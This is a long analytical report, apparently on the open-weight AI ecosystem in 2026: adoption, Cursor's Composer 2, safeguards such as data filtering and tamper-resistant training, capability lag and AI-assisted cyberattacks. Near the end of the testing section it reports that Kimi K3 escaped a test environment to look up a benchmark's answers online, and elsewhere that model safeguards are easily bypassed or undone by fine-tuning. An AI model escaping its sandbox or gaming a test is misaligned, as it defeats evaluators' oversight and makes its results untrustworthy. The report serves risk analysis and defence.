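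Downloads are also a poor measure of use. Lambert and Brand's figures include every request for a model's files, so a test program that fetches a small model a hundred times a day adds a hundred downloads, while a company that fetches a model once and serves it to a million customers adds one. The figures exclude downloads from other sites, such as China's ModelScope. Longpre and colleagues reduce the overcounting from repeated requests by counting each user once a day and ignoring models more than a year old. Their example is OPT-125M, an old Meta model that hardly anyone uses but that the serving program vLLM downloads automatically in its tests.

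About three quarters of the downloads in *The ATOM Report* went to models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had as many downloads as all the tracked models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu together. Some American models look much stronger when compared with models of similar size. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had roughly 17 to 20 times Lambert and Brand's download target for their size class, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 fell short of theirs.

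Lambert and Brand checked their results against OpenRouter, a marketplace that records how much text each model processes. Among the top open models there, the Chinese share rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in 14 months, with DeepSeek and Xiaomi in the lead. Longpre and colleagues chose not to rely on OpenRouter because it has a limited range of users and favours models that are hard to get elsewhere. Still, OpenRouter measures actual use, and its data also show a shift to Chinese models, so the direction of the change seems certain even though its size does not.

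### Products that run on open models

Companies rarely publish which model they use, so the best recent evidence comes from documents that three American companies gave to the House investigation. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarises what the companies disclosed. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps answer guests and hosts in about 80,000 exchanges a day, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Both companies said that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so none of this use would appear in sales figures.

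Companies also build on American open models. According to VentureBeat, the search company Perplexity and several makers of programming tools were building Nemotron 3 Super into their agents in March 2026.

### The dispute over Composer 2

The third company in the investigation was Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. On 19 March 2026 it launched the coding model Composer 2, which it presented as its own work without mentioning a base model. Within hours, a developer who goes by Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a monitoring program and found a model name that contained "kimi-k2p5-rl". VentureBeat and the House report credit an independent developer with the discovery, but The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot's employees.

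Cursor soon confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that about a quarter of the computation had gone into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training. Co-founder Aman Sanger called the failure to name the base model "a miss" and promised to name it next time.

Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, and said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership. VentureBeat asked whether Cursor had originally met the licence's attribution requirement. Moonshot did not mention that requirement in its statement, and the agreement with Fireworks may have had different terms from the licence.

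Cursor then published the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which names Kimi K2.5 as the base model and explains that Cursor chose it for its speed and its results on internal tests, such as how well it predicted the company's own code. Cursor trained it further on mostly code, then used reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions. On Cursor's own benchmark, Composer 2 scored 61.3, up from 44.2 for Composer 1.5.

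Composer 2.5 came out in May and used the same Kimi K2.5 weights. *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) reports that Cursor's training made up 85% of the total computation. If this figure and the one for Composer 2 count the same things, Cursor used three times as much computation on Composer 2 as Moonshot had used on the base model, and nearly six times as much on Composer 2.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 ranked third on an independent index of coding agents.

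Cursor may still drop its Chinese base model. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's maker, Anysphere, in August, and in November the House report revealed that Anysphere plans to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk". *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the company is only exploring this for now. India's Sarvam, by contrast, has started selling Chinese models, according to *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026).

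VentureBeat attributes Cursor's original choice to a lack of large Western models. Llama 4 had disappointed, Google's largest Gemma 3 model had 27 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B uses only 5.1 billion parameters per token, compared with 32 billion for Kimi K2.5. This explanation has weakened since March, because Nvidia, Meta and Thinking Machines Lab have released open-weight models with more than 500 billion parameters.

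### What derivatives inherit

A derivative starts with its base model's weaknesses, and light fine-tuning leaves most of them in place. Every Qwen3 derivative that keeps the original vocabulary splits Ukrainian text into tokens as inefficiently as Qwen3 does. Qwen2.5 had memorised MATH-500 problems, so a model fine-tuned from it will also score too high on that benchmark.

When many products are built on the same model, they can also make the same mistakes. A company might buy two coding assistants so that one can check the other's work. If both run on the same model, they are more likely to miss the same bug, and the company may not know why.

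Political restrictions also carry over to models built on Chinese ones. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese models often refuse questions about subjects like the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, or repeat the government's position. This hardly matters in an assistant that changes hotel bookings, but it does in one that summarises news or helps with history homework. Further training can remove much of this behaviour. In February 2025, Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer such questions.

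The House committees also warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. That could be true of any model, and it is hard to confirm or refute. Their point about tracing is stronger, because someone can adapt and rename a model and build it into a product, and the buyer may never learn where it came from, as happened with Composer 2. The committees' chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product, which would help buyers whatever country the base model comes from.

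### When a developer stops releasing

People who build on a model family also depend on its developer to keep publishing new versions. In mid-November 2026, Alibaba launched its flagship, Qwen4-Max, without releasing the weights, so anyone who wants to build on it has to use Alibaba's service and accept its prices and terms. This is a concern for the many developers who rely on Qwen, but it doesn't yet show that Alibaba is leaving open models. The company had kept some earlier Max models closed too, and most people build on its small models.

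Other developers could stop releasing open models for financial reasons. Interconnects expects Chinese open-weight companies to run into funding problems, possibly before the end of 2026, and thinks their models would start to fall behind three to nine months later. Government policy is another possible cause. According to the House report, the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

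Users of open models can keep running a model they have downloaded even if its developer stops offering it, which customers of a closed service can't do. If Alibaba never released another model, Airbnb could go on running the ones it already has, but they would slowly become outdated and Airbnb would have to fix any faults itself.

Users can also switch models, and Llama's history suggests that they do so quickly. Llama's share of new derivatives fell by three quarters in a year and a half. DoorDash told investigators that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, and that one, which is part of a larger system, would take about six months. This doesn't fit well with the House chairmen's comparison of Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress had to spend $5 billion to replace.

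How much work it takes to switch to another base model depends mainly on how much training a company has added. Airbnb or DoorDash can test a new model on the same customer requests and, if necessary, fine-tune it again. Cursor could keep its training data, simulated sessions and benchmark, but the results of its own training are stored in modified Kimi K2.5 weights, so it would have to repeat most of that computation.

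## Safeguards in models that anyone can modify

A company that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever the developer does, so a developer can't recall a published model that turns out to be harmful. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update of GPT-4o, a hosted model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which users download more than three million times a month. OpenAI could take down the official files, but every existing copy would still work.

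The host of a model can also filter requests and answers, look for signs of misuse, check who its customers are, suspend accounts and patch faults. All of this requires control over the computers that run the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warns that developers lose these options permanently once they publish the weights. The only remaining safeguards are those the developer has built into the model, and further training can weaken its trained refusals, even unintentionally.

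Developers and others have several partial defences:

| Defence | What it protects against | Who must apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Removing hazardous training data | Use of dangerous knowledge or skills, even after some further training | The developer, during training |
| Tamper-resistant training | Attempts to restore an ability the developer has suppressed | The developer, before release |
| Worst-case testing | Release of a model that an adversary could make dangerous | The developer or an outside institute, before release |
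| Staged release | Problems that the developer did not foresee | The developer |
| Hosted-only release | Modification, and any misuse the host can detect | The developer, for as long as it offers the model |
| Separate filter model | Harmful requests from the users of a product | Each company that runs the model |
| Licence bans | Misuse by people who want to stay within the law | The developer writes them, and users have to comply |

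### Removing hazardous material from training data

If a model has never learned a subject, further training can't simply uncover that knowledge; someone has to teach it to the model first. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They tried to keep the models from learning a set of biology facts that are fairly harmless but close to knowledge about biological weapons.

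They built a filter with two stages:

1. A program searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from about 24,000 documents on the subject. About 92% of documents contain too few of these terms to need a closer look.
2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those it considers hazardous.

For the first 500 billion tokens, both filtered models used only the blocklist, which removed 8.4% of the documents, many of them harmless. For the last 50 billion, this strict rule removed 9.4% of the documents for one model, while the blocklist and classifier together removed 5.0% for the other. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

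The standard multiple-choice test can overstate what a model knows, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version of the test that doesn't show the model the options, on which the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models' scores on unrelated subjects and common sense did not fall.

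The researchers then deliberately trained the filtered models on the missing subject. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the compared safeguards added after pre-training withstood.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not many, because anyone who can run a hundred can probably run thousands. They expect good training material to be harder to get, since the dataset and test they used cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material should be even harder to assemble. A filtered model can also use hazardous information that someone includes in the prompt or a search tool retrieves. The models in the study were small and had no instruction training, so the results may not carry over to a model like Kimi K3, which might learn more from the few documents a filter misses.

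Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. Other teams removed toxic text from training data, and their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small share of the documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or comply with a harmful request.

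OpenAI had less success with a milder measure. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), it roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss. The model was still about as good at biology as OpenAI's o4-mini, which had similar general ability and was trained without this reduction. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can still learn a subject from half of the documents.

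#### The reduction in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot has tried the approach on a far larger model, for hacking instead of biology. While developing Kimi K3.1 Pro, the company noticed that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced this to security-related text in mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. The company removed the material from both stages and kept the general programming tasks.

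Moonshot AI made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so the removal came after K3's original pre-training. K3.1 Pro presumably kept what K3 had already learned about security, so the removal reduced its practice more than its knowledge. The *Deep Ignorance* models, by contrast, never saw most of the material.

Moonshot measured the effect with an internal test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model gets three attempts at each task and has to make the program run code of its choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores for four models:

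| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if there are 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |

The removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, but this figure is uncertain. All four scores match a whole number of tasks out of 21, so the test probably has 21 tasks or a multiple of that. If it has 21, the two versions of K3.1 Pro differ by two tasks, which could easily be chance. Moonshot has not published the test, and no published study has checked whether further training restores the lost ability.

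Filtering may be poorly suited to hacking because finding and repairing a flaw in a program takes much of the same skill as exploiting it, and Moonshot wanted to keep the model good at programming. Casper and colleagues list this kind of overlap as an unsolved problem.

According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot wants to avoid publishing weights that raise the overall limit of AI hacking ability. It did not aim to make the model harmless. Maier adds that Moonshot considers K3.1 Pro weaker at hacking than closed models that have been public for at least three months. Under this rule, the acceptable level of hacking ability rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger closed model.

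### Training safeguards to survive modification

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse but leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place. Tamper-resistant training tries to make that knowledge hard to recover. Many methods simulate the modification during training. In a general form, the developer looks for parameters *θ* that minimise

$$L_{\text{keep}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{A}\big[L_{\text{resist}}(A(\theta))\big]$$

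The first term is low if the model does well on ordinary tasks. *A*(*θ*) is the model after a simulated modification, and the second term is low if this modified model still fails at hazardous tasks. The developer averages over various modifications and chooses *λ* to balance the two aims. The simulations add a lot of computation to training. O'Brien and colleagues left out one well-known method of this type because it was computationally demanding and delicate, and because earlier tests had found that it made models less fluent.

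Another method, circuit breaking, trains the model so that hazardous text produces internal lists of numbers perpendicular to the ones it used to produce, while harmless text produces nearly the same lists as before. Later layers then can't properly process the hazardous text. O'Brien and colleagues used circuit breaking as their main baseline because an earlier comparison had found it the most tamper-resistant method available.

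Further training consistently undoes the leading defences, sometimes within dozens of steps, according to a survey by Casper and colleagues. Teams that propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but when other researchers test these defences, the best ones last for several hundred steps. Those that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. The 10,000-step figure in *Deep Ignorance* also comes from the defence's developers, so independent tests might give a lower number.

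The results are probably weak for two reasons. Each method trains against a narrow range of modifications, so one outside that range may still defeat the safeguard. The methods also start with a model that already has the knowledge, and later training seems to hide that knowledge more than erase it. Casper and colleagues suggest applying such methods for longer or during pre-training, but they think some kinds of knowledge may be impossible to remove fully through later training.

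Teaching a model false information did not work either. O'Brien and colleagues used another model to write incorrect versions of the biology documents and added them to the training data. This often raised the filtered models' test scores, perhaps because the false documents still taught them how the subject's terms relate to each other.

Combining data filtering with circuit breaking worked best. Filtering held up better against further training, but it can't prevent the model from using hazardous information supplied in a prompt, which circuit breaking made harder. No combination in the study withstood both kinds of attack at once.

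### Testing for the worst case

Since none of these defences is reliable, a developer needs to know what a model could do without them. Many developers test only how often the released version refuses harmful requests. OpenAI went further before it released gpt-oss in August 2025, training private copies to comply with every request and to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It assumed that an adversary would have expert staff, good training software and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but could not build such a model from scratch.

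Wallace and colleagues compared these copies with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. In biology, the adapted gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek-R1. In hacking, the extra training hardly helped. The model solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints from the testers. It failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or stopped too early.

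OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities already available in open models but would not substantially advance them. This conclusion contributed to its decision to publish the weights. The comparison probably overstated gpt-oss's lead, because OpenAI did not give the rival open models the same training. It may also have understated the risk, because a real adversary might have better data or tools. Wallace and colleagues also warn against judging a release only by what it adds to existing models, because a series of releases could each add a little and together reach a dangerous level.

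Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer has reported a test of this kind. Government institutes partly make up for this, though they usually test models as released. In the United States, the Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is responsible for this testing. In November 2025, CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time, but behind the leading American ones.

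In 2026 the institutes turned their attention to hacking:

| Model | Tester | Main finding | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | Safeguards hardly interfered with the tests | After the weights came out |
| Kimi K3 | AISI and CAISI | Better than GLM-5.2, well below the best closed models | Four days before the planned release of the weights |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI | The most capable open-weight model for hacking | After the weights came out |
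| GLM-5.3 | Japan's AI Safety Institute | More than twice its predecessor's ability to write attack code | After the weights came out |

The most detailed test of K3 is in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs website code. K3 did not manage to run its own code through any of them, while the strongest models succeeded with 20 on average. K3 solved a third of the tasks in Moonshot's own test, which has the same goal, so success rates depend heavily on which software the testers choose.

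The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network, a task of 32 steps that they estimate would take a human expert 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. The network had no active defenders, so these results don't show that K3 could break into a well-protected company. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

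The GLM-5.3 findings were made public through other channels. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) cite CAISI's result in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. In their own tests at Anthropic, a competitor, they found the model's safeguards easy to bypass. 日本時事新聞 reported the Japanese result in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

AISI writes that it made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, which sets its evaluations apart from OpenAI's. Its scores therefore probably understate what the models can do, and an adversary who adapts them might do better. Scores can also be too high, because a model with internet access may look up the solutions. OpenAI blocked every website it could find with answers to its hacking tasks, and Constantin reports that K3 escaped from a test environment in August to find a benchmark's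 answers online.

A developer can cancel or change a release in response to the test results only before it publishes the weights. After that, the results mainly help companies and governments prepare.

### Staged release, filters and licences

Moonshot began offering K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. For K3.1 Pro, the gap was 12 days. During such a gap, the developer can watch how people use the model and outsiders can test it, as AISI and CAISI did with K3. But less than two weeks is a short time to find a problem, fix it and test the new version.

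Other kinds of partial release are still experimental. A developer could publish most of a model's layers and keep the rest on its own server. Every new token would then have to travel between the two computers, which is slow, and outsiders might reconstruct the missing layers. Encryption could in theory prevent people from running a model without the developer's cooperation, but according to Casper and colleagues, it is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, less than a fiftieth of the size of ChatGLM-6B.

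Hosting a model instead of releasing its weights is the strongest of these measures, and a developer can also restrict who uses it. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, to selected organisations that defend software. Fasano and colleagues write that the model was used to find more than 10,000 flaws in important programs before attackers had a comparable model. Restricting access protects people only until someone publishes the weights of a similar model.

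A developer can also publish a separate filter model that checks requests and answers. A bank that runs an open model as a customer assistant can use the filter to block harmful requests, but someone who runs the model privately can leave it out. Few people have the hardware to run a model as large as K3, so filters at hosting companies could still cover most of its users, but only if every major host uses them.

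Licence bans, such as BLOOM's 13 forbidden uses, give a developer grounds to act against a company but don't stop anyone who ignores them. To enforce a ban, the developer must first recognise its own model inside someone else's product. Researchers have developed statistical tests that compare two sets of weights and show whether one model derives from the other. These tests need access to both sets of weights, so they would not have helped with a hosted product like Cursor's Composer 2. Developers can also hide a watermark in the weights, but making one that survives modification and stays hidden is difficult.

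### What researchers can do with weights

Safety researchers who use a model through an interface can only send requests and study the answers, though some hosts also allow limited fine-tuning. With the weights, they can also read the values the model computes internally, change them and observe the effect, or retrain the model and compare it with the original. They can repeat an experiment years later on the same version, which a host might have altered or withdrawn. AISI's Model Transparency team depends on open weights for some of its work.

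In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues found that data filtering and circuit breaking looked about equally effective when they tested models only by asking questions. They then trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia articles unrelated to the hazardous subject. The filtered models still didn't know the subject, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. A company that fine-tunes a model for its own harmless purposes could therefore remove such a safeguard without noticing, and a developer that tested the model only by asking questions would have no reason to expect this.

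O'Brien and colleagues have published the weights of their filtered and unfiltered models. Other researchers can compare the models' internals and look for the difference between a model that lacks knowledge and one that has it but does not output it.

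## The capability gap, misuse and the case for and against release

No one can withdraw model weights once they are published, so the argument over release depends heavily on what a model adds to the tools people already have. Closed models are still ahead of open ones, by two to ten months depending on the test. The harm that open models add is harder to measure.

### How to measure the gap

The usual method takes an open model's score, finds the first day on which a closed model scored at least as high, and counts the time in between:

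$$\text{lag}=t-t_{\text{closed}}(s)$$

Here *s* is the open model's score and *t*<sub>closed</sub>(*s*) is the day a publicly available closed model first reached it. The end point *t* is either the day the open weights were released or the day of the measurement.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares old and new models on a single index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the K3.1 Pro weights. By 3 December 2026 the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scores 323 and was 177 days behind. Moonshot had offered K3.1 Pro as a hosted service 12 days before it published the weights, and the lag is 52 days if counted only to that earlier date.

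Other groups measure the lag of open models with different tests. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index and averages the lag of the leading open models. Its *Open-weight models* also lists results for hacking and for reasoning about photos of half-built furniture. Dborin's *Prediction* (2026) averaged the lag over 18 benchmarks. Mozilla fitted curves to data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks models can complete. Another analysis covered 17 benchmarks and separated those with public questions from those with private ones.

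| Measured by | Test | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Capabilities Index | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Capabilities Index | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | Public questions | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | Private questions | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| Dborin | Average of 18 benchmarks | June 2026 | Just under 5 months |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
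| Mozilla | Length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture photos | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 3 months |
| Raschka | Progress Index, Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 6 months |

### Why the results differ

Estimates of the capability gap differ most between public and private tests. Public questions may end up in training data, as happened with Qwen2.5 and MATH-500, and developers can also train on similar questions. This seems to help open models more than closed ones, since open models' lag nearly doubles when the questions are secret. But private tests may exaggerate the gap. Some testers run open models through outside hosts to keep the questions from leaking, and a faulty set-up there lowers the scores. OpenAI also had access to material from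 FrontierMath, one of the private tests, which may have raised its own models' scores.

The size of the gap also depends on the kind of task. On 70 short hacking tasks, AISI found GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated attacks with many steps, it only matched Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI gives the second result less weight because it comes from fewer tests and because a model with the hacking skill can still get stuck through poor planning.

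Progress in coding makes the gap between open and closed models look smaller. In June 2026, Dborin extended the trend in Artificial Analysis's main index and projected that open models would catch up on 3 December. He didn't trust the result, because much of the improvement came from coding and the average gap across all 18 benchmarks had hardly changed in two years. On 3 December, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on a related index from the same company.

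Results for single models are also noisy. Epoch AI scores Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, at 151.6 points, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed 151.6 five months before K2.6 was released. OpenAI's GPT-5 had passed 148.4 more than eight months before, and GPT-5.5 Pro reached 159.3 three days after. Some of this uncertainty probably affects all the models alike, but it is still a good reason to prefer averages across models.

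Mozilla's figures give an idea of what such a lag means in practice. The length of the tasks that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so with a lag of 4.4 months they handle tasks

$$2^{4.4/5.5}\approx1.74$$

times as long. Opus 4.6 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person about 12 hours, and an open model 4.4 months behind would do so at about seven. For many users seven hours is plenty. Interconnects describes a market in which closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, and open models then make those tasks much cheaper.

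All these measurements show how long ago closed models could do what open models can do now, but people who defend computer systems want to know when open models will match today's closed ones. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will repeat the jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Developers may also have had such models for some time before releasing them.

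A model's lag alone does not measure how dangerous it is. By Raschka's count, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it in July 2024, about the same as K3.1 Pro at its release. But Llama 3.1 405B roughly matched GPT-4o, which was of little use to a hacker, while K3.1 Pro can write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in the Linux kernel.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds to what would have happened anyway. People who want to do harm would still have closed models, search engines, textbooks and ordinary hacking tools if the developer withheld the weights.

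Suppose attackers use a newly released model to break into 60 companies in a year. If they would have broken into 45 of these anyway with other tools, the release added 15 break-ins. If defenders used the same model to prevent five other break-ins, the net addition is ten. Only this net figure bears on whether the developer should have published the weights, although the total of 60 is the easiest to find and gets the most attention.

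Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure in 2024. An analyst specifies the threat, then assesses how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences cope with it. The analyst then presents evidence that open models make the threat worse, estimates how easily society could defend itself against the increase, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found that much of the research on misuse at the time skipped some of these steps, usually the comparison with existing tools.

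How much risk a release adds depends on the baseline. Each release becomes one of the existing tools against which people judge the next, which is why OpenAI's researchers warned that many small increases in risk could add up to a dangerous one. Closed models are also an awkward baseline, because a criminal may not be able to use a hosted model's abilities if the host refuses the request or closes the account.

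### The attacks of autumn 2026

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The damage ranged from outages to compromised systems. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* discusses agentic offensive frameworks, which are programs that direct a model through an attack. Security teams originally used them to test their own defences. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, quotes NCSC officials as saying that attackers combine these frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to hosted models without permission.

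The officials name open models and resold access as alternatives but don't say how many attackers used each. If every open model disappeared, some attackers would presumably switch to resellers. They would then be easier to stop, because a host can close the accounts a reseller depends on.

Open models did not make new kinds of attack possible. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC found that none of the weaknesses was new and that the tools gave a typical attacker "no new capability". They did make attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. Cheaper attacks still add harm if they lead to more attacks. In AISI's July figures, one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro also got less far than the others. DeepSeek later raised its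 peak price for output by a factor of 4.5, which would still bring the cost of the V4-Pro attempt to only about $5.

Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, whom Johnson also quotes, describes attackers using older models, such as DeepSeek's, whose safeguards are easy to overcome. Withholding the newest weights would not have affected those attacks. The available evidence doesn't link the rise to Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which came out in July and August. The spread of the frameworks, of which the NCSC considers Artex the most prominent, may explain the timing better.

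The NCSC adds that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw, but this doesn't mean the marginal risk is zero. A company that left a password key on a public server was always exposed, but the key might once have gone unnoticed for years. Now a program can find it in minutes.

A case from earlier in the year suggests that closed models are not a very safe baseline either. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a low-skilled hacker who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in partly automated attacks on at least 14 companies. The models flagged only ten requests in more than 1,000 sessions. Uren thinks the same man could now do as well with Qwen 3.6 on his own computer. If so, Qwen's release added little to what he could already do, except that nobody can now cut off his access.

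Releasing a model's weights may add more risk when timing is critical. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes, but users had not yet received them. This was a test, so it is evidence of ability, not misuse. Closed models that are better at hacking could presumably do the same, but their hosts can watch for such requests, while anyone can run GLM-5.3 unobserved.

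Taken together, the autumn evidence makes it likely that open models contributed to the rise by making ordinary attacks cheaper, but it can't show how many attacks would not have happened without them. It doesn't cover biology, where the evidence still comes from tests such as OpenAI's on gpt-oss.

### Arguments for release and the replies

Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, bases his case for release on ownership. He gives three examples. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with hardly any commercial market. Farmers in East Africa diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released all of it. Krikorian argues that none of them had to ask permission, and that no company would have rented them equivalent models.

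One reply is that these projects don't need a model that can attack a web browser. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI says that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. That position leaves room for most releases, but it is harder to maintain over time. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics card match the best closed models within a year, so a limit based on capabilities that affects only a few giant models today would soon cover ones that run on a gaming computer.

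A hospital or ministry can run an open model without sending data to anyone, and no provider can change or withdraw the model. AISI counts both as benefits, but attackers get the same privacy and reliability.

Defenders of openness also argue that outsiders can examine a published model and find its faults, and much safety research does depend on this. When a fault is found in ordinary software, the developer releases a corrected version and most users install it. But people who want to misuse a model have every reason to keep the uncorrected version. Loui's account of attackers using older models fits this.

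Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that openness helps defenders more than attackers. His company used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach that involved OpenAI, and he says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated because a criminal group can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can.

The NCSC's David Chismon agrees with Papadatos for now. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports Chismon's view that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little if an automated attack fails, but an automated defence that shuts down the wrong machine can do as much damage as a break-in. When Chismon wrote this in September, software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates and nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. His agency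 reported one two months later. This gives his view some support, though it may only hold for the first stage, because old weaknesses are slow to fix but each needs fixing only once.

Price and competition are the arguments for release that matter most to companies. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2, and anyone with harmless work to do can make similar savings. Open models also limit what closed developers can charge, and they let a country or company avoid depending on a few American firms. Lambert (2026) opens *Open Language Models*, a lecture to AI safety students at Harvard, by asking who should control the technology and whether open platforms can be controlled at all. People who worry most about concentrated power answer the first question differently from those who worry most about misuse, and better benchmarks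 won't settle that disagreement.

The main argument against releasing a dangerous model is that AISI calls the risk "persistent and irreversible". This is a reason to wait whenever the danger is uncertain and potentially large.

Uren responds that waiting achieves little because someone else will soon publish a similar model. He calls keeping such models from criminals "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to focus on security instead. He is probably right that no restriction will hold for long, but even a temporary delay is useful. AISI treats the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers can exploit them with open models. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview was an attempt to use that time.

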